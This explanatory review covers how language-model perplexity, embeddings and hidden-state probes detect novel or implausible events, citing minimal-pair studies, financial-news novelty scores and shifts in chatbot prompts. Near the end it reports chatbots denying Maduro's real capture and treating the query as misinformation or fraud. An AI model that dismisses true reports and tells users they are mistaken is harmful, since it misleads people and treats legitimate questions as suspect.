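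New input is easier to detect in batches than in single texts if the scores within a batch are independent. For example, a monitor might average the scores of 100 texts every hour, giving 8,760 batches a year, ten of which consist entirely of reports on new events. A threshold that flags one ordinary batch in a thousand gives about nine false alarms a year and catches nearly all ten new batches. If scores in the same batch have a correlation of 0.1 and the threshold is adjusted to keep the same false alarm rate, the monitor catches on average fewer than one of the ten.

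All of these figures are optimistic in one respect, because part of the AUROC of 0.65 they are based on comes from dates, and perhaps from memorised passages, rather than from novelty.

### Tests for drift in a batch

Besides comparing average perplexities, an operator can use the word-counting classifier of Meeus and colleagues to test whether two batches of text come from different sources. The operator labels a reference sample "old" and the incoming batch "new", trains the classifier on most of the texts and tests it on the rest. An AUROC well above 0.5 indicates that the batches differ, and the words most useful to the classifier indicate how they differ. Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test. To judge whether the result could be due to chance, the operator shuffles the labels many times and repeats the procedure each time.

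Near-duplicate reports distort this test as well. If copies of one agency story appear in both the training and test portions, the classifier can succeed by recognising the story. The operator should therefore keep all reports of an event in the same portion, and shuffle labels by event instead of by article. An incoming batch that covers only one event then provides only one independent observation, too few to test reliably whether the source has changed.

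Duan and colleagues recommend calculating the share of each text's seven-word sequences that occur in the training data, then comparing the distribution of these shares across the batch with that of a held-out sample. This requires access to the training data, so an outside operator would have to use a reference collection instead. A third approach, dataset inference, combines the model's own scores across many texts in a statistical test designed to show whether a whole dataset was in the training data.

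Embeddings offer a further option, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares similarities within and between two batches:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 × E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are embeddings of two texts from the first batch, b and b′ are embeddings of two from the second, and k measures how similar two embeddings are. If both batches come from the same source, the three averages cancel, apart from sampling error. With a suitable k, the test can detect a difference in the shape of the two distributions, which a comparison of mean embeddings cannot.

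These tests are much more sensitive than a score for a single text, but they respond to any change in the mix of texts, including ordinary drift in what people write about. The word-counting classifier would probably separate a hundred reports of the meteorite strike from a hundred routine articles almost perfectly, with "meteorite" among its most useful words. It would probably separate a hundred reports of a cup final just as well, using the names of the two clubs. The AUROC could be the same in both cases, although an editor who read the two lists of words would know at once which event had never happened before.

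## Sentences about unlikely and impossible events

In real news, unusual events tend to be described with unusual words, so a high score on an article could reflect either. Minimal pairs separate the two. The sentences in each pair differ in one word or only in word order, but one describes an ordinary event and the other a strange one. Psychologists have written hundreds of these pairs to study how people read, and researchers have since used them to test whether language models give the strange sentence a lower probability.

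### Swapping who does what to whom

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models on pairs of sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so word frequency cannot explain a difference in probability. A model got a pair right if it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability. BERT and RoBERTa do not read from left to right, so the researchers used a close substitute for probability with those two models.

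In 128 of the pairs, the swap puts an object in a role that requires a living being, which usually makes the event impossible. In another 129, both participants are people or animals, and the swapped event is usually just unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". The table shows the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly, with the result from people's average ratings for comparison:

| | Possible or impossible | Likely or unlikely |
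|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| GPT-J | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| MPT | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| People | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with model size, but MPT, the largest model at 30 billion parameters, still scored well below people. The difference between living and non-living participants does not fully explain the gap between the columns. On a separate set of pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both events are possible and the object is never alive, the models averaged 0.89 and people scored 0.99.

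The right-hand column matters more for a news monitor, because unprecedented events rarely break rules about which kinds of things can buy, teach or vote.

### Without a matched sentence

Monitoring is also harder than these figures suggest, because a monitor has no ordinary version of the same sentence for comparison and must apply one threshold to sentences about nannies, lions and laptops. When Kauf and colleagues pooled all the sentences, the scores of plausible and implausible ones overlapped heavily. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of likely and unlikely events differed by 0.38 on average, while the models' scores differed by only 0.06.

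Most of the variation came from the words. Across models and types of pair, the correlation between the scores of a sentence and its swapped version ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. Suppose that the scores of both versions follow normal curves with equal spread, and that their correlation is r. If the model ranks a share a of the pairs correctly, then for sentences drawn at random from different pairs

AUROC = Φ(√(1 − r) × Φ⁻¹(a))

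Φ is the normal distribution function from the previous section, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For BERT on unlikely events, a is 0.77 and r is 0.95, which gives an AUROC of 0.57. For RoBERTa on impossible events, a is 0.98 and r is 0.57, which gives an AUROC of 0.91. These estimates are rough because real scores may not follow a normal distribution, but they show how a score can rank three-quarters of matched pairs correctly and still do little better than chance on single sentences.

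A model's score for an event also depends on the wording. Kauf and colleagues compared pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer". People's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at between 0.27 and 0.56. Two equally plain newspaper reports of the same event could therefore get quite different scores.

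### Words that fit the topic

In pairs with swapped roles, every word fits the subject equally well. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, varied this as well. They asked whether a model gives possible events higher probabilities than impossible ones when the words that fit the topic describe the impossible event. One set of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends in one of five ways:

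| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

The sentences are identical up to the last word, so only that word and the full stop after it can make their probabilities differ. The researchers used 154 English pairs for each comparison and 57 Mandarin ones. They tested only base models, which have had no training as assistants. The text of the paper gives their number as 35, although its list of English scores has 40. The table shows the share of English pairs in which three of the larger models gave the possible event the higher probability:

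| Possible and impossible endings | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, stamp | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| doctor, medication | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| patient, stamp | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| patient, medication | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| guest, stamp | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| guest, medication | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

In the last row, where the impossible word fits the topic and the possible one does not, no model did better than chance. For example, models tended to give a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". Accuracy ranged from 0.17 to 0.43 in English and from 0.22 to 0.50 in Mandarin. With 154 pairs, 0.43 is within two standard errors of chance, but 0.17 is far below chance.

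Larger models did no better. BLOOM's three smallest versions outperformed its two largest, and both Gemma 2 models did much worse than the earlier Gemma models. Michaelov and colleagues also tracked ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, during training. Between step 1,000 and the end of training, the largest model's accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.92 on pairs like "doctor" and "medication", but fell from 0.37 to 0.29 on pairs like "guest" and "medication". All these models are small by current standards, but the trend gives no reason to think that size alone would solve the problem.

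Models probably make this error because text usually stays on its subject, so training to predict it raises the probability of words related to what came before. This usually gives the right ranking, because the words for typical events are also related to their context, but it fails when the related word describes something that cannot happen. Michaelov and colleagues checked this explanation with a regression that also accounted for each word's frequency and for people's plausibility ratings. Relatedness still had a strong effect in the expected direction. Frequency did too, so a rare word can make a possible event look less probable than an impossible one.

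### A headline in familiar words

News could produce the same effect. The invented headline "US Senate votes to abolish presidency" describes an unprecedented event, but all its words are common in political reporting, unlike an emerging word such as "Novichok". The headline "US Senate votes to abolish mohair subsidy" describes a minor vote on farm spending. Suppose the probability of "presidency" after "abolish" is one in 2,000 and that of "mohair" is one in 50,000. If each headline has eight tokens and the other tokens are equally predictable, the farm headline has 50% higher perplexity, so a monitor would rate the mohair vote as the more novel event.

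This is an inference, since Michaelov and colleagues tested no headlines. Their hardest comparison also involves an impossible event, whereas both of these votes are possible. Their comparison of "doctor" with "patient" is closer to the presidency headline, because both words fit the topic and both events could happen. Llama 3.1 gave the typical event the higher probability in 90% of such pairs, and in all pairs where the unusual word did not fit the topic, as with "doctor" and "guest". Replacing "tax" with "presidency" would therefore probably raise the headline's perplexity, but by less than an off-topic word would.

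By this reasoning, the meteorite report is an easier case than the abolished presidency. "Meteorite" is unrelated to parliamentary debates, so its first appearance should be surprising, though averaging over the article would hide most of the effect.

### From improbable to inconceivable

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) obtained a more favourable result for sentence probability. They wrote 70 sets of short phrases about everyday activities, and each set has a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. In one set, someone bakes a cake inside an oven, an air fryer, a freezer or a sigh. An impossible event breaks a law of nature, while an inconceivable one makes no literal sense in any world.

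Average surprisal rose in the expected order across the four categories in all five neural models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for how common each ending was. A baseline that used only counts of word sequences from 2.6 trillion tokens did not reliably separate the four categories, so the neural models had learned more than which words occur together.

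These results do not contradict those of Michaelov and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues did not compare possible endings unrelated to the context with impossible endings related to it. An average can also rise even if many individual pairs are in the wrong order. Hu and colleagues suggest that their results are better than those of Kauf and colleagues because their events are physical, while many of the earlier ones are social. A context in which an actor wins a battle is easier to think of than one in which someone chills a drink with snow. If Hu and colleagues are right, political news is closer to the social events, where results were worse.

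These differences would also have little effect on the perplexity of a whole article. For the largest Llama 3 model, average surprisal per token was 1.16 higher for improbable endings than for probable ones, another 1.40 higher for impossible endings, and another 1.30 higher for inconceivable ones. If these figures use natural logarithms, replacing a two-token probable ending with an improbable one would raise the perplexity of a 400-token article by about 0.6%. An inconceivable ending would raise it by about 2%.

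Surprisal did not match people's judgments of the least likely events. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the probable events 92 on average, the improbable ones 46, the impossible ones 5 and the inconceivable ones 4. They treated the last two as equally unlikely, but the models' surprisal differed between them and varied widely within each. One reason is that a sentence and the event it describes can have different probabilities. In a story about a wizard, "dragon" may be the most predictable word. Surprisal can also reflect faults in the language. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compares ordinary sentences with ungrammatical, pragmatically odd and semantically odd ones, and concludes that probability does not reliably identify the ungrammatical ones.

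Another reason, which Kauf and colleagues point out, is that people write about extraordinary events far more often than those events happen, and rarely mention trivial ones. Newspapers are an extreme example, with thousands of articles about plane crashes and hardly any about safe landings. A model trained on them may therefore predict accounts of disasters easily, even though disasters are rare.

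The wording of a report can also make a strange event less surprising to a model. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested nine models on sentences about characters such as Mary, who digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork. Calling Mary "a surprising person" instead of "a boring person" made "fork" considerably less surprising to every model, though it remained less probable than "shovel". It is plausible, though nobody has shown, that opening a news report with "In an unprecedented move" has the same effect on the words that follow. If so, a phrase that alerts human readers to unusual news would lower the perplexity of the news itself.

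### Directions in the hidden states

A model's hidden states may contain information about an event that is hard to recover from the model's probabilities. The probability of the next word depends on topic, frequency, grammar and style, while a direction in the space of hidden states can reflect mainly one property. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) found directions that sort sentences into the four categories of Hu and colleagues, often more accurately than probability does.

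To find the direction that separates, say, probable from impossible events, they took the pairs of sentences from that study and ran each sentence through the model. They recorded the hidden state at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence, and calculated

v = (1/n) × Σᵢ (rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻)

Here rᵢ⁺ and rᵢ⁻ are the hidden states for the probable and impossible sentences in pair i, and n is the number of pairs. Averaging the differences tends to cancel what is specific to each pair, such as how an oven differs from a freezer as an object, and to keep what the pairs share. For example, if the differences for two pairs are (2, 3) and (2, −3), their average is (2, 0).

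To classify a new pair, the researchers computed the dot product of v with each sentence's hidden state and took the sentence with the larger value to be the probable one. They chose the layer by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the original pairs and checking which layer classified them best. They then tested the directions on three other collections, including Kauf and colleagues' sentences and the ones about parking tickets and cures.

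In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or outperformed sentence probability, on average, for every pair of categories tested. Results were mixed in the six smaller models, where probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events. The directions mostly ranked sentences correctly even on the pairs in which the impossible word fitted the topic, where probability was systematically wrong. The failure that Michaelov and colleagues found therefore comes at least partly from using sentence probability as the measure, and does not prove that the models lack the relevant information.

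Lepori and colleagues also examined people's judgements of single sentences. They fitted one regression to a sentence's positions along three of the directions and another to its probability, and used each to predict the share of people who would call the event possible. They give these examples, using Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

| Event someone is about to carry out | People who called it possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from probability |
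|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, but the directions also predicted people's answers better across the three sets of judgements they analysed. Adding the directions to two models' hidden states during text generation made the continuations stranger, which suggests that the models use this information rather than merely contain it.

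### Why Mahalanobis distance misses them

Mahalanobis distance can easily miss this information, even though hidden states contain it. Lepori and colleagues needed labelled sentences to find the directions, and Mahalanobis distance uses none. It squares the deviation along each direction, divides it by that direction's ordinary variance, and adds up the results, so a shift along a single direction is easily lost in the total. Suppose that unprecedented events shift an embedding by three standard deviations along one direction out of 2,000. A detector that used only that direction would have an AUROC of 0.98, while Mahalanobis distance would have one of 0.54. Squaring also removes the sign of each deviation, so an unusually plausible text gets the same increase as an equally implausible one.

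One of the study's baselines complicates this argument. Lepori and colleagues computed principal components, the directions of greatest variance, from unlabelled Wikipedia text. On pairs where the impossible word fitted the topic, these did about as well as the directions learned from labelled examples, so the relevant information can lie along a direction in which ordinary text varies a lot. However, the researchers still used labelled pairs to choose the component and layer, and the components did not work as well on pairs with swapped roles.

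Even so, this doesn't help Mahalanobis distance, because that measure gives the least weight to directions with high variance. The background corpus used for relative Mahalanobis distance also has no plausibility labels.

### What a detector would need

Designers could instead build a monitor around a learned direction in the model's hidden states. They would need access to those states and a collection of news texts labelled as routine or unprecedented, with closely matched wording across the two groups. If the unprecedented texts were mostly about disasters and the routine ones about sport, the direction would mainly separate disasters from sport.

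The labels would also have to match the kind of event the monitor is meant to detect. Kauf and colleagues trained classifiers on hidden states and found that one trained on impossible events did not generalise to unlikely ones. Improbable events are also not necessarily unprecedented. People chill drinks with snow, and someone wins the lottery most weeks. A detector for improbable events would therefore flag many of the events reported in an ordinary newspaper. To detect that something has never happened before, a monitor needs information about what has happened, which a direction learned from sentences about cakes and freezers may not capture.

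Most of the tests above compare the plausibility of two matched sentences, but a monitor needs a threshold that it can apply to one text at a time. The regressions that predict people's judgements are closer to this task because they apply to single sentences. However, those sentences are short and similar in form, and the regressions were fitted to people's answers to other sentences in the same collection. Designers would have to set the threshold on routine news and check that it holds across topics.

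A monitor could score each sentence in an article and flag the article if any sentence crosses the threshold. With a false alarm rate of 1% per sentence and independent errors, it would flag 22% of ordinary 25-sentence articles. Averaging the sentence scores would reduce false alarms but also weaken the signal from the one sentence that states the event.

These sentences also differ from news in that they appear without context. Kauf and colleagues note that with enough backstory, even a laptop buying a teacher can become plausible, for people and for models. News articles routinely supply a backstory, with a cause, witnesses and an official statement. By the third paragraph of the meteorite report, the hidden state at each full stop reflects all of that, and a direction learned from isolated sentences might no longer detect anything strange.

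An operator could instead ask a model whether an event is plausible. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people's plausibility labels about as well as people agreed with each other. But on events that were only somewhat implausible, such as a hockey player catching a football on a football pitch, the best model's accuracy was 57%. A chatbot that judges a true report implausible may also tell the user that the event never happened, a risk that does not arise when the operator only computes a score in the background.

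## Crisis news and deployed systems

A real crisis produces thousands of reports on the same event, written by people who do not yet know how it will end. Researchers have scored archives of these reports for unusual language and content, using phrase counts, topic models and a small neural network rather than large language models. Some evidence also comes from the prompts people send to deployed chatbots and from the answers chatbots gave on the day of a startling event.

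### Unusual phrases in financial news

*Does Unusual News Forecast Market Stress?* (Mamaysky and Glasserman, 2016) scores 367,331 news articles from 1996 to 2014 about 50 large banks, insurers and property companies. It compares two phrases from September 2008, "the collapse of Lehman" and "cut its price target". Each contains one negative word, so counting negative words gives them the same score, but only the first was unusual compared with earlier financial news.

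Their measure is closely related to log-perplexity. For each month, they took the 5,000 most common four-word sequences and calculated

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ × log mᵢ

Here pᵢ is how large a share of the month's sequences were sequence i, and mᵢ is the probability of its fourth word given the first three. They estimated this probability from two years of earlier articles:

m = (earlier uses of all four words + 1) / (earlier uses of the first three + 4)

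By October 2011, for example, "negative outlook on" had appeared 688 times, each time followed by "any". That month, during the European debt crisis, "negative outlook on France" appeared 13 times. If all 688 earlier uses fell within the two years, "France" has a probability of 1/692 and a surprisal of 6.5 in natural logarithms.

The measure is most sensitive to familiar phrases with new endings. An entirely new phrase scores much lower. If "meteorite struck the" has never occurred, the formula gives whatever word follows it a probability of 1/4 and a surprisal of only 1.4. A single report also has almost no effect on the measure, because only the month's 5,000 most common phrases count.

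In September 2008, when Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the top contributor among phrases with a negative word was "nyse order imbalance" followed by a number in the millions. Earlier New York Stock Exchange imbalance notices had mostly given smaller numbers. The phrase reflects the market turmoil, but it ranked so high because a standard notice appeared many times with one detail changed.

The monthly unusualness of negative phrases had a correlation of 0.48 with the VIX, an index of the stock market volatility that investors expect. The share of phrases that were negative, which does not measure novelty, correlated almost as strongly, at 0.46. In forecasts of individual companies' volatility, the share of negative phrases explained 14 percentage points more of the variation than a control measure did. Unusualness added 9 points, and the product of the two added 22. These gains were much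 smaller when the forecasts also included past volatility.

Unusualness was more informative when combined with tone. The journal version, *Does Unusual News Forecast Market Stress?* (2019), reports that unusual positive news predicts lower volatility, so a monitor that measured only novelty could not distinguish good surprises from bad ones. Both versions test whether the score predicts volatility, not whether it identifies unprecedented events.

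Glasserman, Mamaysky and Qin (2023), in *New News is Bad News*, replaced the phrase counts with a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model that processes a text one word at a time. They used 1.6 million Reuters articles about large American companies, published between 1996 and 2022. Each month they retrained the network on the previous six months of news and scored the new month's articles by their log-perplexity.

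The network has only 177,488 parameters, about 900 times fewer than Pythia-160M, but this is the closest thing to a record of perplexity through several real crises. The main variable is the change in the average score from a year earlier, which ranged from −0.140 to 0.188. This corresponds to changes in perplexity from a 13% fall to a 21% rise, with a standard deviation of about 6%. Each monthly average covers about 5,000 articles, so these changes are little help in judging whether any one article would have stood out.

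The score was high during the financial crisis of 2007–08, but one of its largest peaks came earlier, in January 2007. An article that month warned that a lack of progress in reining in the mortgage lenders Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac "leaves the economy at risk". The network gave "risk" a low probability in that sentence. By 2008, when the US government took control of both lenders, the news was much worse but its wording was easier to predict, and the probability of "risk" had risen sharply.

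Another peak, in November 2010, coincided with reports that Ireland might default on its debts. A third, in October 2014, came as the Federal Reserve ended a programme of bond purchases, which was not a catastrophe. Glasserman and colleagues picked out the articles behind these peaks afterwards, when it is easy to find a meaningful story in any month's news.

Their forecasts are a fairer test. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a stock market return about 2.8% lower over the following year. But when they predicted returns outside the fitting period, using the score reduced the squared error by at most about 5% compared with using the recent average return.

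The network's vocabulary is also limited to 10,000 words, and every other word becomes the same "unknown" token. If "meteorite" is excluded, the network processes "a meteorite struck the parliament" exactly as it would the same sentence with any other excluded word in place of "meteorite".

### Crisis coverage becomes more uniform

A model that keeps learning from the news soon stops assigning low probabilities to new phrases. In May 2012, "a failed hedging strategy" appeared 53 times in the articles that Mamaysky and Glasserman collected, as newspapers reported trading losses at JPMorgan. If they had included May in the reference text for June, the formula would have given "strategy" a probability of 54/57, or 95%, after "a failed hedging". They therefore left the three most recent months out of the reference text.

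Two studies of Danish newspapers show what happens when the reference is very recent. Nielbo, Baglini and colleagues (2021), in *News Information Decoupling*, analysed front pages from December 2019 to June 2020, a period that includes the first wave of COVID-19. They used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each article as a mixture of these topics. An article's novelty is its average difference from those of the previous week:

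N(j) = (1/w) × Σ JSD(sⱼ, sⱼ₋d), summed over d from 1 to w

Here sⱼ is the topic mixture of article j, and w is 7. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical mixtures and 1 for mixtures with no topic in common.

Suppose there are only two topics, politics and health. If one article is 90% politics and the next is 90% health, the divergence between them is 0.53. If the first is instead 80% health, the divergence is 0.01. Novelty measured this way is therefore low when every story covers the same crisis, however extraordinary the crisis is.

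The researchers also calculated "resonance", an article's novelty minus its average difference from the articles of the following week. It is high when an article departs from earlier coverage and later coverage resembles it. Before Denmark's first case, on 27 February 2020, more novel content tended to have more resonance. As the country moved towards lockdown, novelty fell while resonance initially rose, and the usual relationship no longer held. Nielbo and colleagues call this pattern "news information decoupling".

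A follow-up by Nielbo, Haestrup and colleagues (2021), in *When no news is bad news*, estimated when novelty changed in six national newspapers. It fell in all four broadsheets and largely recovered afterwards:

| Newspaper | Before | During lockdown coverage | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Berlingske* | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| *Jyllands-Posten* | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| *Kristeligt Dagblad* | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
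| *Politiken* | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The estimated starting dates of the change in these newspapers ranged from 7 to 13 March, close to the lockdown on 13 March. The two tabloids, *BT* and *Ekstrabladet*, showed no such change. This qualifies the earlier paper's claim that its results held for all of Denmark's national newspapers.

A language model's perplexity may not have fallen along with novelty. Nielbo and colleagues compared each article with the previous week's coverage, while a deployed model's training data usually stays the same for months. A report from April 2020 could closely resemble reports from late March and still be unlike anything from before the pandemic. Whether a monitor's score rises or falls during a crisis may depend on how often someone updates its reference set.

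Such uniformity makes averaging over many reports less useful, but it could itself be a signal. A monitor could measure how much incoming texts differ from one another and raise an alarm when this variety suddenly shrinks. This might detect a crisis that newspapers describe in familiar words, because no single article has to look strange.

The Danish studies don't show how reliable such an alarm would be. The statistical model in the follow-up assumed exactly two changes in each newspaper and estimated their most likely dates, with data from the whole period already available. The researchers did not test how often novelty falls when there is no disaster. They leave open whether events such as the moon landing or the fall of the Berlin Wall would produce the same pattern. A general election or a World Cup might well produce it too.

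Recognising a change as it happens takes longer than finding it afterwards. Mamaysky's *News and Markets in the Time of COVID-19* dates a break in the relationship between news and financial markets to mid-March 2020. The paper's statistical test could have revealed this break by the end of April, about six weeks later, when people already knew there was a pandemic.

### Shifts in what users ask

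Seegmiller and Preum (2026) provide evidence from deployed chatbots in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. After removing duplicates and keeping only the opening English prompts and their replies, they had 479,000 examples. They call their evaluation method LENS.

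They divided the prompts by time into 12 successive periods, by user into groups based on when people joined and how much they used the service, and by location into nine cities or regions. They then fine-tuned three openly available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts and replies from one part of the data and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model's replies with those of an "oracle", a copy of the same base model trained on data from the same source as the test prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge which reply was better.

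The researchers compared training and test prompts with four measures:

- MAUVE groups embeddings into clusters and measures how far the two sets of prompts overlap. A value near 1 means that they are very similar.
- The Δ-score also uses embeddings. It is the chance that a random test prompt is more typical of the training prompts than a random training prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift.
- Perplexity measures how badly the model fine-tuned on the training prompts predicts the test prompts.
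- BLEU, a score designed for judging translations, counts shared word sequences. Higher values mean more overlap.

The table gives the averages and how often the model trained on other data lost to the oracle or beat it. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Change between training and test | MAUVE | Δ-score | Perplexity | BLEU | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.0100 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
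| Different user group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
| Different region | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0186 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.57 | – | – |

The perplexity figures must be on a transformed scale, because ordinary perplexity is never below 1. Only comparisons between rows are informative, and they are not encouraging. Perplexity was about twice the random baseline for a change of region, but barely above it for later periods and slightly below it for different user groups. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models were originally trained on so much data that they could predict even shifted prompts fairly easily. That fits the earlier argument that a broadly trained model can predict many rare kinds of text well.

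MAUVE clearly distinguished all three changes from random samples, but its ranking of them did not match how much they harmed performance. The change of user group was the smallest by MAUVE, BLEU and the Δ-score, yet the models lost 87% of comparisons there, twice the rate for later periods.

The experiment's design probably explains part of this mismatch. For test prompts from a later period, the oracle's training data covered everything up to and including that period, so much of it came from the same months as the other model's data. For user groups and regions, all of the oracle's data came from the group or region being tested. This gave the oracle a much larger advantage in those two cases, so the loss rates are not directly comparable.

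MAUVE tracked the loss rate more closely within a single kind of change, which is a fairer test. As the gap between training and test periods grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate rose. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54. A model trained on the Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons on the California ones, compared with an average of 88% across regions.

The paper describes its overall average loss rate of 73% as a large drop in performance, but this is the share of head-to-head contests lost, and a reply can lose by a narrow margin. For later periods, the model with older data lost 54% of the contests that were not ties, which is a mild disadvantage, since two equally good models would each lose about half. The user-group figure of 98% may be so high because some heavy users sent almost the same prompt repeatedly. The researchers removed exact duplicates,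 but an oracle may still have trained on near-copies of its test prompts.

The Δ-score also shows how well an embedding measure would work on individual prompts. Ignoring ties, one minus the Δ-score is the AUROC of a detector that flags the least typical prompts. This AUROC is 0.56 for later periods, 0.53 for other user groups and 0.63 for other regions. MAUVE could separate the same kinds of data clearly because it compared 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others.

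In a small sample that the researchers read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format, including templates for generating image descriptions. Some of the regional difference was due to language, since at least one of the supposedly English prompts from Paris was in French. A monitor for shifts in prompts would have detected changes in how people used chatbots, but none of these changes involved a crisis, so the study does not show how the monitor would respond on the day of an unprecedented event.

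### A true event that a chatbot denied

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The chatbot Perplexity, which is unrelated to the perplexity score, also denied the event and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

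The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, and WIRED described the wrong answers as expected behaviour. Marcus likewise argues that language models are stuck in the past and unreliable when something new comes up. CJR instead blames the automatic process that decides whether a question needs a search. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, this time it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

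CJR's explanation fits the evidence better, since the same training cutoff did not prevent a correct answer two days later. That evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI may have intervened in the meantime. Marcus found the problem gone within a couple of hours and suspected a quick fix. Both explanations could also be partly right, with the old training data making a wrong answer likely and the failure to search leaving it uncorrected.

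The episode is only one question about one event, and nobody recorded the question's perplexity or embedding distance, so it is unknown whether either was high. ChatGPT might have denied the capture because the model represented it as implausible, which the experiments on hidden states suggest is possible. It might equally have relied on old text in which Maduro was still president, without any internal sign that the question was unusual. A novelty monitor could have helped only in the first case.

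A spokesperson for Perplexity told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and according to CJR, this led it to devote less computing power to the answer. If so, the system detected something suspicious about a question on a real event but then examined it less carefully, when the same flag could have triggered a search.

### A model's sense of the date

An assistant may also reject recent news because it has the wrong date. Operators often try to prevent this by stating the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the assistant receives before the user's message. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether this works.

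They distinguish the year a model states when asked from the year its verb tenses imply, which they also used to estimate training cutoffs. A model learns the two differently. Before its training as an assistant, the smaller OLMo 2 model gave widely varying answers when asked for the current year. Afterwards it consistently gave 2023, the most common year in the new training data. Its verb tenses reflected the original training text and changed little.

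The researchers then told a version of this model that the current year was some other year, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the right year 94.6% of the time but used tenses that matched it in only 1.7% of cases. Nine further models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also had trouble. The best of them, a Qwen3.5 model, always stated the right year but used matching tenses only 53% of the time.

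These figures exaggerate the practical problem, because no operator needs a chatbot to act as if the year is 1900 or 2250. For the OLMo model, 1.7% of 351 years is six matches, and the year implied by its tenses always fell between 2019 and 2030. All six matches must therefore lie within those twelve years, so the prompt worked for about half of the most realistic years.

This is still a poor basis for relying on the prompt. A chatbot could correctly state that it is 2026 while still predicting text as if 2026 were in the future. If so, recent news may keep some of its extra perplexity even after the operator supplies the date, although nobody has measured this.

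Changing the tenses required a more drastic method, editing the model's parameters directly. This brought the year implied by the tenses within six years of each target tried, but the model still said 2022 or 2023 when asked the year. Editing the stated year changed the model's answer but not the implied year. A correct answer to "What year is it?" is therefore weak evidence that a model will treat a report from that year as current.

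### From surprise to a good response

Treating an implausible claim as false is often sensible. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that only one in 100 questions to a chatbot about the sudden capture of a head of state concerns a real capture, and the rest come from rumours, fiction or mischief. A chatbot that always denies the capture is right 99% of the time. But on the day of a real capture, almost all such questions are about the real event, so it is wrong nearly every time.

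A search can correct this. Suppose it finds several independent reports from news agencies, and such a result is 10,000 times as likely if the event is real than if it is not. The odds go from 99 to 1 against the event to about 100 to 1 in its favour. High surprise is therefore a reason to look for evidence, but it should have little influence on the conclusion once good evidence arrives.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, warn that when one model both judges a video and looks for evidence about it, its first judgement may bias how it interprets what it finds. Their system therefore splits the tasks between two models. One looks for contradictions, signs of editing and factual errors in the video itself, while the other searches the web. A small trained network combines their verdicts.

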